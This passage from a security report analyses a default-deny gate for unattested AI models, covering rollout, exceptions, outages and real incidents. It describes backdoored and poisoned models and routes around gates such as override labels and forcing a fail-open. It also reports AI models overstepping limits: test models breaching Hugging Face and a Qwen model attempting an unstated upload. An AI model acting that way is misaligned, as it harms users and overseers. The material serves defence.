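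The table below applies the rule to complaint-sorter-2b, which its publisher has not signed. In the sandbox trial, an engineer downloads it by name to an isolated test machine and can delete it by hand. The second column covers the same download if somebody puts it into production, and the third covers it after the bank has taken it through quarantine and signed a local attestation.

| | Sandbox trial | Production, same download | Production, after quarantine |
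|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (A) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Identity (I) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ingress (G) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Revocation (R) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deficit | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct admission? | Yes | No | No |

The bank can add the model's digest to its deny-list, but suppose it can't yet find and stop every running copy quickly. That gap in revocation keeps the model out in the last column, not the missing signature. Brandes lists signatures as one of several ways to reach the top identity score, and a digest that the gate enforces is another. To admit the model, the bank could build the ability to stop every copy quickly, or it could reduce the model's authority, for example by having staff confirm each of its decisions.

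The answer depends heavily on the authority score, which reviewers could dispute. The model sorts internal copies of complaints, so one reviewer might score it 3 as a regulated workflow, while another might score it 2 as a controlled server with access to internal systems. With a 2, the model in the last column would pass. In a similar example from Brandes, software for managing cloud resources passes with an authority score of 2 and fails with a 3.

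Brandes assigned all the published scores alone, so nobody yet knows how often reviewers would agree. Brandes built the framework from six kinds of artifact, including container images and open models, and chose those six because organisations visibly treat them differently, so a good fit to them is weak evidence for it. Brandes did not use a seventh kind, servers that give language models access to outside tools and data, to build the framework. Vendors are creating catalogues and gateways for these servers, as the framework predicts, but Brandes accepts that this doesn't show that organisations have converged on using them.

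Brandes also proposes a proper test. Two people would independently score 40 to 60 cases, and a fixed script would predict how each organisation handles its artifact before anyone recorded what it actually does. Even accurate predictions would show only how organisations that are closely audited behave, not whether the rule prevents attacks. The rule also deliberately excludes a model's behaviour, so a backdoored model could score 3 on every control.

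Google already varies how strictly it gates its own software. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the deployment gate for Borg, the system that runs Google's services. Services with access to user data have to pass the gate, while development and testing jobs without sensitive data can run with fewer controls. Each policy is tied to the identity a service runs under, so the same code can be subject to different rules when it runs under different identities. The precedent is less direct for models, because Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code and uses alternative controls for it.

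A lenient rule for sandboxes also lets in the attacker's altered Granite. The bank can tolerate that on a machine with nothing to steal, as long as the production gate checks every model from scratch. A month of trouble-free use in a sandbox shouldn't count as approval, and production servers shouldn't load models from sandbox storage.

### From no checks to refusal

A bank that has never checked its models can't start refusing the unapproved ones overnight without breaking services. It could introduce the gate in these stages:

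1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the digests of the models on every server, with an owner for each service.
2. **Logging only.** The gate checks each deployment and records what it would have refused, but admits everything.
3. **Warnings.** The gate still admits everything, but tells the person deploying an unapproved model that it will later refuse it.
4. **Enforcement in one environment.** The gate starts refusing models in a test environment, then in a production service that can tolerate a delay.
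5. **Enforcement across production.** New environments start under the rule, and models that were already running have a deadline.

Logging shows the bank what enforcement would break. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Google also began with a dry run, which revealed existing problems without disrupting production. But the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the policy after only a brief period of monitoring to check that the rules are correct. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend writing a policy for a whole part of the organisation, so that it covers new projects automatically.

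The warning stage provides no protection. If an attacker deploys "ledger-summariser-2b" during this stage, the gate identifies it as unattested and unregistered but still lets it serve customers. According to Sigstore's documentation, the policy-controller sends the warning to whoever made the request, in this case the attacker. A log may help the security team find the model later, but the attacker may already have what he wanted. KServe's proposed "warn" mode would have the same limit. The bank should therefore set an end date for the stage before it begins. Otherwise, each team that isn't ready will have a reason to extend it.

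Models that are already running need separate treatment because enforcement can affect them even when nobody deploys anything. Kubernetes regularly replaces pods, for example when a machine fails, and the gate treats each replacement as a new request. Tenable's *CIS Google Kubernetes Engine GKE v1.1.0 L2 Master.audit*, which reproduces a security checklist for Google's managed Kubernetes service, warns that existing images may need attestations before this happens. Without them, the bank's gate could refuse its first request when a machine fails at night and a model that has run for a year needs a replacement pod.

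The bank can prevent this with a dated list of the digests in use. Suppose it takes the inventory on 1 March and starts enforcing the rule on 1 May. Each entry records a digest, the service that uses it, an owner and an expiry date, such as 1 September. Until the entry expires, the gate admits new copies of those exact bytes for that service. Afterwards it refuses them unless somebody has reviewed the model and given it an ordinary entry.

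The bank should take the inventory before announcing it, and add no models to the list afterwards. Otherwise, an engineer or an attacker could avoid a review by deploying a model the day before the inventory. A model's presence on the list shows only that it was running on 1 March, and it may have been compromised by then. The bank should therefore leave out any model that ought to have a signature but doesn't, such as an unsigned Granite, and investigate it immediately. It should review the listed models with the most authority first.

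The bank also has to decide what happens to running copies of a model when its entry expires. Google's internal gate checks running jobs against their current policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't comply. The bank could do the same for expired entries and stop a model immediately only when the bank has withdrawn approval. Each notice should set a deadline, because a model that never restarts could otherwise stay in service indefinitely.

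### How much reviewing the rule creates

A refusal creates work for whoever reviews the model. If N is the number of models requested each month, u the share that are unattested and h the hours each review takes, the monthly review load is N × u × h hours.

These figures are invented for illustration. Engineers at the bank request 40 models a month, 85% of them unattested, and a full review takes six hours. Reviewing the 34 unattested models therefore takes 204 hours a month. Two reviewers with 120 hours each per month can do that and have 36 hours left over.

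The bank also has 130 unattested models on its dated list, which need 780 hours of review. At 36 hours a month, that would take nearly 22 months, longer than the four months between 1 May and 1 September. If reviews took eight hours each, new requests alone would need 272 hours a month, and the reviewers would never reach the old models.

Scaling the review to the model's authority changes this considerably. Suppose only nine of the 34 unattested models are meant for production, and the other 25 need a half-hour check before a sandbox trial:

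| | Full review for every model | Full review for production only |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 34 × 6 = 204 hours | 9 × 6 + 25 × 0.5 = 66.5 hours |
| Time left for old models | 36 hours a month | 173.5 hours a month |
| Time to clear 130 old models | Nearly 22 months | About four and a half months |

The second plan still misses the September deadline by about two weeks, so the bank should retire some old models or set a later date. It shouldn't rush the reviews, because an overloaded reviewer may start approving models after a glance. The calculation leaves out signed models from new publishers, which still need a policy entry, and sandbox models that later move to production. The bank can replace the invented figures with real ones after a month or two of logging.

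### Exceptions and emergency overrides

Someone at the bank will eventually need a model that the gate blocks. An exception gives them permission in advance to skip a rule, while an emergency override lets them skip it immediately and explain afterwards.

Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* describes an exception as a separate record that lets chosen resources past a particular policy, so administrators don't have to edit the policy itself. Exceptions also work with policies that verify images. Administrators can narrow an exception by listing the images or values it permits, according to CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno release 1.16* (2025).

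Exceptions can also expire automatically. *Temporary Policy Exceptions with Kyverno* (2023) demonstrates a setup that deletes each new exception after four hours. Its example exempts one user's pod from one rule. But an admission check acts only on requests, so a pod admitted under the exception can keep running after the exception is deleted. To limit how long a model runs, the bank also needs a check like Google's on models that are already running.

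An exception for a model should be specific enough that the gate can enforce it. For example:

- **Model:** the digests of every file in complaint-sorter-2b, version 2
- **Use:** sorting internal complaints
- **Reason:** version 1 crashes on long messages
- **Approver:** the security lead on duty, who did not request the exception
- **Expiry:** 72 hours after approval, for running copies as well as new ones
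- **Follow-up:** a full review, with a named reviewer

Emergency overrides usually involve less checking beforehand and more afterwards. On Borg, a developer can set a flag that bypasses the gate, but must give a justification. The gate then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. It also looks for jobs that started this way when it checks running jobs.

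Google Cloud offers a simpler version, called "break-glass". According to its guide *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, an engineer adds one label to a pod's description, and the pod runs even if the policy forbids its images. Google's audit log records the event whether or not the images would have passed. On Cloud Run, another Google service, the engineer also enters a reason, according to *Using breakglass Cloud Run*.

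A label is convenient in an emergency, but anyone who can write a pod's description can use it to override the gate unless the bank restricts who may do so. That restriction would also have to cover an older annotation that Google still accepts for the same purpose. If an engineer leaves the label in the template from which Kubernetes creates pods, every later pod created from it will bypass the gate too. Google's threat-detection service reports these deployments under the heading "Defense Evasion" (Google Cloud, *Defense Evasion*), because an attacker could use the label as easily as an engineer. Someone at the bank should review each event the same day and ask the engineer about it through another channel.

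Permanent exceptions gradually replace the rule. If the bank grants three exceptions a month and none expires, it will have 36 after a year and 108 after three years. With a 30-day limit, it would have about three at a time. The oldest permanent exceptions are the least likely to have an owner who remembers why they were granted.

An exception's scope matters even more than its duration. Suppose a copying error loses Granite's signature file, and an administrator waives the signature requirement for anything named Granite. The removal attack then works again. A waiver limited to the digests of one known copy would still block altered weights.

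Google Cloud's deployment gate lets customers exempt images from Google or other outside suppliers by name. According to Google Cloud, the gate always permits an image whose name matches a pattern on the exemption list, and a pattern can end in a wildcard. A wildcard entry is in effect a permanent exception for any image that the supplier, or anyone else who can write to that address, later puts there.

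Reports can hide exceptions. Kyverno normally records the result as "skip" when an exception applies, but it introduced an option to record "pass" instead, so that planned waivers don't make a team's dashboard look worse (Kyverno, 2025). A manager who saw only passes would think that every model had met the rule. The bank should leave the setting on "skip" and report the number of active exceptions and the age of the oldest.

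### When the gate cannot check

Sometimes the gate can't check a model's signature because the verification service is down. If the gate refuses models during an outage ("failing closed"), a fault or an attacker can stop the bank's deployments. If it admits them ("failing open"), anyone who can cause an outage can get an unverified model through.

Kubernetes leaves this choice to the administrator. Before it creates a pod, it can send the request to a webhook, an outside program that answers yes or no. A setting called failurePolicy determines what happens when no answer arrives: "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it through. The default is "Fail", according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, but tools built on Kubernetes make different choices:

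| Gate | When the check fails | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, a policy tool from the Open Policy Agent project | Admits by default | Later audits look for violations |
| Google's gate for its managed Kubernetes service | Admits | The audit log records why |
| Block's gate for container images | Refuses, with a 10-second limit | Temporary errors allow a retry |

Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains why Gatekeeper, by default, admits requests when it is unavailable. Suppose a cluster loses all its machines, and with them every copy of Gatekeeper. If Gatekeeper failed closed, adding a machine would require its approval, but it couldn't run until there was a machine. The cluster would stay down until somebody deleted Gatekeeper's webhook configuration.

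A webhook that fails closed can block the requests needed to restart its own pods. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells an outage in which this happened, citing an account by the company Jetstack. Running several copies of the webhook helps only if they don't fail together. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* describes an incident with a faulty data-centre zone, involving a Kyverno webhook that was set to fail closed and ran at least two copies.

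Styra, which sells policy tools, concludes in *Fail Open Mitigation* that webhooks covering all resources should fail open, with monitoring to find what got through. That is reasonable for a webhook that can prevent a cluster from repairing itself, but a model gate doesn't need such broad coverage. The bank can apply it to pods that serve models and exempt the cluster's own components, so an outage stops new copies of models but doesn't affect the machines or networking. The bank must then keep ordinary engineers out of the exempt namespaces, or they could use them to bypass the gate.

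If a gate for models failed open, an attacker would have another way to deploy the altered Granite. He could flood the verifier with requests until it stopped answering, then ask to deploy the model. Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* says that Google's gate would admit an image in these conditions, and Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* gives the result as "unknown". The verifier might recover within minutes, but the altered model would keep running until someone read the log and removed it.

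Failing closed limits the attacker to causing a delay, but the delay can be serious if, for instance, the bank urgently needs to replace a faulty model. Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) suggests that critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. The bank could therefore let the sandbox gate fail open and the production gate fail closed. Even then, anyone who can delete the webhook's configuration can turn the gate off, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to that configuration through webhooks. Few people should have that permission, and each use of it should raise an alarm.

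A gate that works by changing pods can leave a model unchecked if it fails open. Sigstore's validator, for example, adds a verification step to each labeled pod. If the validator fails open, the pod starts without that step. Kubernetes advises letting webhooks that modify requests fail open, but only with a separate check on the final result. The bank could add a second rule that refuses any model-serving pod without the verification step.

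#### Stored verdicts

The gate can avoid many of these refusals by storing the results of earlier model checks. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, does this for container images. Its gate stores results for an hour, mainly to avoid repeating a check when one image starts in hundreds of pods. It also stores refusals of images that are unsigned or have invalid signatures, since another attempt would give the same result, but not temporary errors such as network timeouts, because the next attempt might succeed.

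Block's gate stores each result under the text of the image's address, which is safe only if the address includes a digest. A model gate should store results under the model's digest, together with the approved name, use and policy version, so that it can't reuse old results after the policy changes.

With stored verdicts, a gate that fails closed can still handle the most common request during an outage:

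| Request during an outage | Fail open | Fail closed | Fail closed, with stored verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of a model that recently passed | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| An approved model that the gate hasn't checked before | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| An altered Granite | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |

The bank must choose how long a verdict lasts. If the gate checked Granite at 9:00 and the verifier failed at 9:30, a one-hour verdict would let new copies of the model start only until 10:00. A 24-hour verdict would cover most outages, but a model whose approval the bank withdrew at noon might still start the next morning. To prevent this, the gate can keep its own copy of the deny-list and check it even when the stored verdict is "valid". Like any revocation list, that copy needs an expiry date.

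Block keeps its stored results in memory, so they disappear if the gate restarts. That doesn't matter much when the results are stored for speed, but a bank that relies on them during outages should keep them on disk, signed by the gate so that an attacker can't add fake ones.

#### Checking without a network

Some checks don't need an outside service. Verifying a signature requires only the signer's public key, which the gate can store. Sigstore's policy-controller accepts a saved copy of the keys and certificates it should trust, so it can work in a cluster with no internet access. But an administrator must then replace the keys by hand. If nobody does, the gate will refuse models signed with a newer key, and it may keep trusting a stolen key that the publisher has already replaced.

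A list of approved digests is even simpler. A built-in Kubernetes rule can compare the digest in a deployment request with the list without a webhook, although the download step still has to check the files. Unattested models that the bank has examined are therefore among the easiest to check during an outage, because the bank controls both the approval and the key used for the local attestation.

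That leaves models that the gate has never checked and can't check offline. If the bank urgently needs one during an outage, it can use the emergency override, which Google also treats as a backup for when its internal gate fails. Limiting the override to one digest, with a named approver and a reason, lets the bank deploy that model while the gate continues to refuse everything else.

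## What the rule would have stopped in real incidents, and what it cannot stop

Investigators have documented real attacks on models and on the software that runs them, though the attacker who alters Granite is invented. We can test the bank's default-deny rule against these real attacks. The rule admits an unattested model only if the bank has approved its exact digests or signed a local attestation. Investigators rarely mention whether a malicious model had a signature, so several of the gate results below are inferences.

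### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

In early 2024, JFrog, a company that sells software-security tools and scans new uploads to Hugging Face, reported about 100 models there with harmful payloads (*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*). A new user called baller423 had uploaded one of them, goober2, with code hidden in its pickle file. Loading the model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to a remote server that lets the server's operator run commands on that machine.

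It isn't clear how many of the 100 were real attacks. JFrog says it counted only models with harmful payloads, but it also says most "malicious" payloads on the hub are experiments by researchers and bug hunters. The server that goober2 contacted was on a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model had a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog count, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. This is less than 0.04%, though a scan counts only the payloads it recognises.

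The bank's gate would almost certainly have returned "unattested" and "unregistered" for goober2 and refused it. Signing the model wouldn't have helped baller423, because the bank has no entry for that signer. The bank's ban on pickle files would also have stopped it. Hugging Face's scanner marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe, but users could still download them, and JFrog's researchers got a test model past the scanner without a warning. JFrog has since integrated its own scanner into the hub.

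But a production gate might have come too late, because a data scientist may well try the model on a laptop first, and this payload runs as soon as the model loads. To protect laptops too, the bank would have to make them fetch models from its internal store instead of the hub.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), an account named Open-OSS copied the model's description and told users to run a script that came with the files. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated those numbers, so they could easily have gotten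 past a gate that admitted unsigned models above a set number of downloads.

The gate would have refused this model as well, but a careless review could have let it in later. The script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could have changed the malware after the bank approved the script's digest, without changing any file in the repository. A digest covers only the files that the gate hashes, so the bank should also refuse any loading script that fetches more code, and block internet access from its model servers.

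An attacker may not always need a lookalike name. If a publisher deletes its hub account and a stranger registers the abandoned name, an allow-list entry for that account would admit the stranger's models, but an entry for specific digests or the publisher's signing key would not.

### LiteLLM and the software around the model

LiteLLM is a Python package for calling language models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an API token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It also included a file that runs whenever Python starts, even in programs that never use LiteLLM (Proulx, 2026).

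A gate that checks only model artifacts would have flagged nothing, because LiteLLM isn't part of a model. The bank could have verified every byte of Granite and still lost its credentials through LiteLLM, which passes requests to the model.

If the bank had applied the same rule to software packages, the malicious versions of LiteLLM would probably have been labelled "unattested", but so would the genuine versions before them. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for tying releases to an automated build and attaching attestations, only after the attack. A gate that refused every unattested package would therefore have blocked both, and the bank would have needed another way to admit LiteLLM.

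An allow-list of digests from earlier LiteLLM releases would have blocked the malware. An entry for the name "litellm" would have admitted it, because the attackers had put the malware into a package that many people already trusted. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected for a similar reason, because its developers had pinned the versions of its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations at the time took the latest version.

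PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions and put the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because at LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installations a week, 40 minutes would bring only 60,000 to 80,000 installations of all versions.

### axios and the attestation that disappeared

A week later, an attacker took over a maintainer's account for axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and published two malicious releases on the npm registry, 1.14.1 for the current line and 0.30.4 for an older one. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, compared 1.14.1 with its predecessor and found that only one of 86 files differed. That file listed an extra package for npm to install, and the package downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

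SafeDep's *axios Compromised* uses the registry's records to show that axios 1.14.0 had a SLSA provenance attestation and came from the project's automated build. The malicious version, 1.14.1, had no attestation and was published by hand from an account with a new email address. A gate that refused unattested packages would have blocked 1.14.1, as would a rule against provenance downgrades, like pnpm's.

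Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports the maintainer's statement that he had set up automated publishing for the 1.x releases but still used a long-lived token for the older 0.x line. Release 0.30.3, the one before the malicious 0.30.4, therefore probably had no attestation either, although SafeDep's data doesn't show whether it did. If it had none, comparing the two releases would have revealed no downgrade, and refusing all unattested packages would have blocked the harmless 0.30.3 as well as 0.30.4.

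In the current release line, the missing attestation was visible as soon as the version appeared. VentureBeat reports that the first infections came after 89 seconds and that a commercial scanner flagged the attack within six minutes. Kurmi estimates that npm removed 1.14.1 after almost three hours. Users can turn on pnpm's "no-downgrade" setting to reject a package without provenance when the project used to have it, although VentureBeat says that no gate does this.

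Another defence, recommended by PyPI, is to wait a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and axios releases, which the registries withdrew within hours. Waiting is less useful against a backdoor in a model's weights, which may stay hidden for much longer.

### Backdoors in the weights

PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, put false information into the model itself. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes it as a lie-injecting model on a public hub that looked just like the real one. As a demonstration, PoisonGPT shows only that such attacks are possible, although AISLE offers it as proof that they have happened "in the wild".

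The gate would presumably have returned "unattested" and "unregistered" for PoisonGPT and refused it. It might have done the same for the genuine model, since the OMS signing software did not appear until 2025. In that case the refusal would have protected the bank but not shown which copy was real. The bank could have found that out by comparing the digests with those of a copy from the original developer.

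In 2026, researchers at ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment with a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Slight changes to the first of the layers that process text turned it into BadSeek, which inserts a chosen web address into the code it writes. The author plotted the differences between a normal model and a backdoored one to show how hard they are to interpret.

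What the bank's gate would return for ProjectDiscovery's model depends on how it arrives:

- If an engineer downloads it from an unfamiliar account, it is unattested and unregistered, and the gate refuses it.
- If an attacker puts it in place of a Qwen model whose digests the bank has approved, the digests don't match the entry. The result is "invalid", and the gate refuses it.
- If the complaints team asks for it and the reviewers miss the backdoor, the bank signs a local attestation. The result is then "valid", and the gate admits it.

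The third route is the main weakness of any policy that admits unattested models after a review, since a well-hidden trigger can pass the review. Only a ban on all unattested models would close that route.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production database while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions to the test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. It is unclear from ITPro's account whether anyone altered a model on the hub.

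A thief with a publisher's stolen credentials might be able to replace that publisher's models without breaking into the hub again. If the publisher is on the bank's list of known signers, the gate would refuse the replacement whether or not the thief deleted the old signature.

For unsigned models, the bank's protection depends on when it recorded the digests. If it approved complaint-sorter-2b in June, it can download the same revision again and compare the two copies. If it first downloaded the model in August, it has no earlier copy and must ask the publisher or another organisation for a digest from before the breach.

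### What a valid attestation leaves open

In the two package attacks, the attackers published malicious releases outside the usual build process. Attackers with more patience or better access might have obtained real attestations.

The axios attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account as well as his npm account. Datadog Security Labs report that the GitHub account had more permissions than the account of the maintainer who first responded, so that maintainer couldn't lock the attacker out. Kurmi observes that the short-lived tokens used in automated publishing can't be stolen the way a long-lived token can. But an attacker with enough control over a repository might not need to steal a token, because he could add malicious code and start the normal release process. The build system would then sign an accurate statement that it had built the package from that repository. It isn't known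 whether the axios attacker could have done this, or why he published by hand.

A takeover of IBM's signing account would let an altered Granite model through the bank's gate in the same way. PyPI recommends that projects require a review before each publication. The review helps most if a second person does it, since an attacker who controls one account could otherwise approve his own release.

An intruder in the build system doesn't need the signing account. The attackers used Trivy's place in LiteLLM's build process to obtain a token. If they had instead altered the package during the build, an automated signing step would have signed the altered files.

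A publisher can also be dishonest. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes fine-tuning a Qwen model so that a secret phrase would make it steal data, and asks the reader to imagine a model's creator doing this on purpose. The creator's signature would verify, because the files would be exactly what the creator meant to release. A signed account of the training could omit the harmful part. The bank can reduce the damage by denying the model any network access or sensitive data it doesn't need.

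An honest publisher can release a harmful model without knowing it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer. Ten poisoned training examples made a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the user's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise. Paxton-Fear did the fine-tuning herself, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to slip ten examples into somebody else's training data. If someone managed it, the publisher would sign the model in good faith.

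Finally, an authentic model may behave badly without any attack. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a short test text to a server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and the model had stated in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. Restrictions in the test environment blocked the upload, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

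Outside researchers doubted that the model was spying. Alibaba may have trained it on practice tasks that routinely saved files to the company's own servers, and the model could have learned to do so by default. The researchers also objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete, so the results don't show how often it would do this unprompted. Cohere is a potential competitor of Alibaba.

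If Alibaba had signed the model and the bank had approved it, the gate would have returned "valid" whether the upload came from malice or careless training. The network restrictions stopped the upload, and the bank would need them just as much for signed models. A signature also doesn't show that a release is current, so the bank's entries name versions or digests as well as signers.

### Whether signing creates false confidence

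Some developers worry that people will trust a signature too much. Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's blog, argues that provenance is not the strong defence against current attacks that the software industry takes it to be, because attackers now take over the identities that people trust. It still considers provenance useful as one part of a defence.

The blog's example is a malicious dependency that reached OpenAI's build system, which followed a movable tag instead of a fixed commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. The blog describes the dependency's provenance as valid because it came from npm and from the right publisher. If the dependency was axios 1.14.1, however, SafeDep's registry data shows that it had no provenance attestation. The blog seems to use "provenance" to mean the account that published a package, not a signed attestation.

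That confusion gives the objection some support. If an experienced developer can mistake the right account name for valid provenance, a busy manager at the bank could easily take "valid" to mean "safe" and cut the behavioural tests. These incidents don't show how often people treat "valid" as "safe". The bank can make that mistake less likely by having the gate report what it verified, such as "IBM signed these files, and the bank approved them for internal summaries".

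A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, but it helps investigators by narrowing the list of people who could have altered the model. Anyone with access to the hub account, the mirror or the bank's storage could have changed an unsigned copy of Granite. If IBM's signature verifies, any change must have happened before signing or involved IBM's signing account.

Attestations can also expose an attacker who avoids the normal release process. PyPI makes this argument, and the axios 1.14.1 attack supports it. StepSecurity, Kurmi's company, says its automated analysis listed the missing attestation among six warning signs. SafeDep concludes that the registry records were enough to identify the attack before anyone analysed the code.

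Signed records also help an organisation find and remove every copy of a bad release. After the attack, LiteLLM published the digests of the earlier releases it had audited, so users could check whether their copies were clean. Digests are more reliable than version numbers for this. The axios malware replaced one of its own files after running, so the harmful package, version 4.2.1, reported its version as 4.2.0. An administrator who searched for 4.2.1 could have wrongly concluded that the machine was clean.

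If IBM announced that somebody had misused its signing account between 3 and 9 June, a bank that had kept the signing records could suspend every model the account signed in those seven days, before anyone knew which ones were harmful. If the bank had only a list of digests, which it can keep without any signatures, it would have to wait for IBM to identify each bad file.

### The cases compared

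These cases are not enough to estimate what share of attacks the rule would stop. Investigators discovered and published all of them, so unnoticed attacks are missing, and the axios case is included because an attestation disappeared. The cases also leave out the harmless unattested models that the rule would refuse. The table assumes that the gate covers the place where someone loads the file and, for LiteLLM and axios, that it also checks software packages.

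| Case | What the attacker or publisher changed | Likely gate result | Would refusing unattested artifacts have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Hugging Face models, 2024 | New uploads with code that runs on loading | Unattested and unregistered | Yes |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | A lookalike model that gives false information | Unattested and unregistered | Yes, perhaps along with the genuine model |
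| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | A copied description with a malicious script | Unattested and unregistered | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Malware in two new releases | Unattested | Yes, probably along with genuine releases |
| axios 1.14.1, 2026 | One added dependency | Unattested, though its predecessor had an attestation | Yes |
| axios 0.30.4, 2026 | The same added dependency | Unattested | Yes, probably along with its genuine predecessor |
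| ProjectDiscovery's Qwen, 2026 | A backdoor in the weights | Unattested and unregistered, or invalid if it replaces an approved copy | Yes, unless a reviewer misses the backdoor and approves it |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No altered model established | None | Unknown |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 | Nothing, as the model was authentic | Valid, if Alibaba signed it and the bank approved it | No, if it had a valid attestation |
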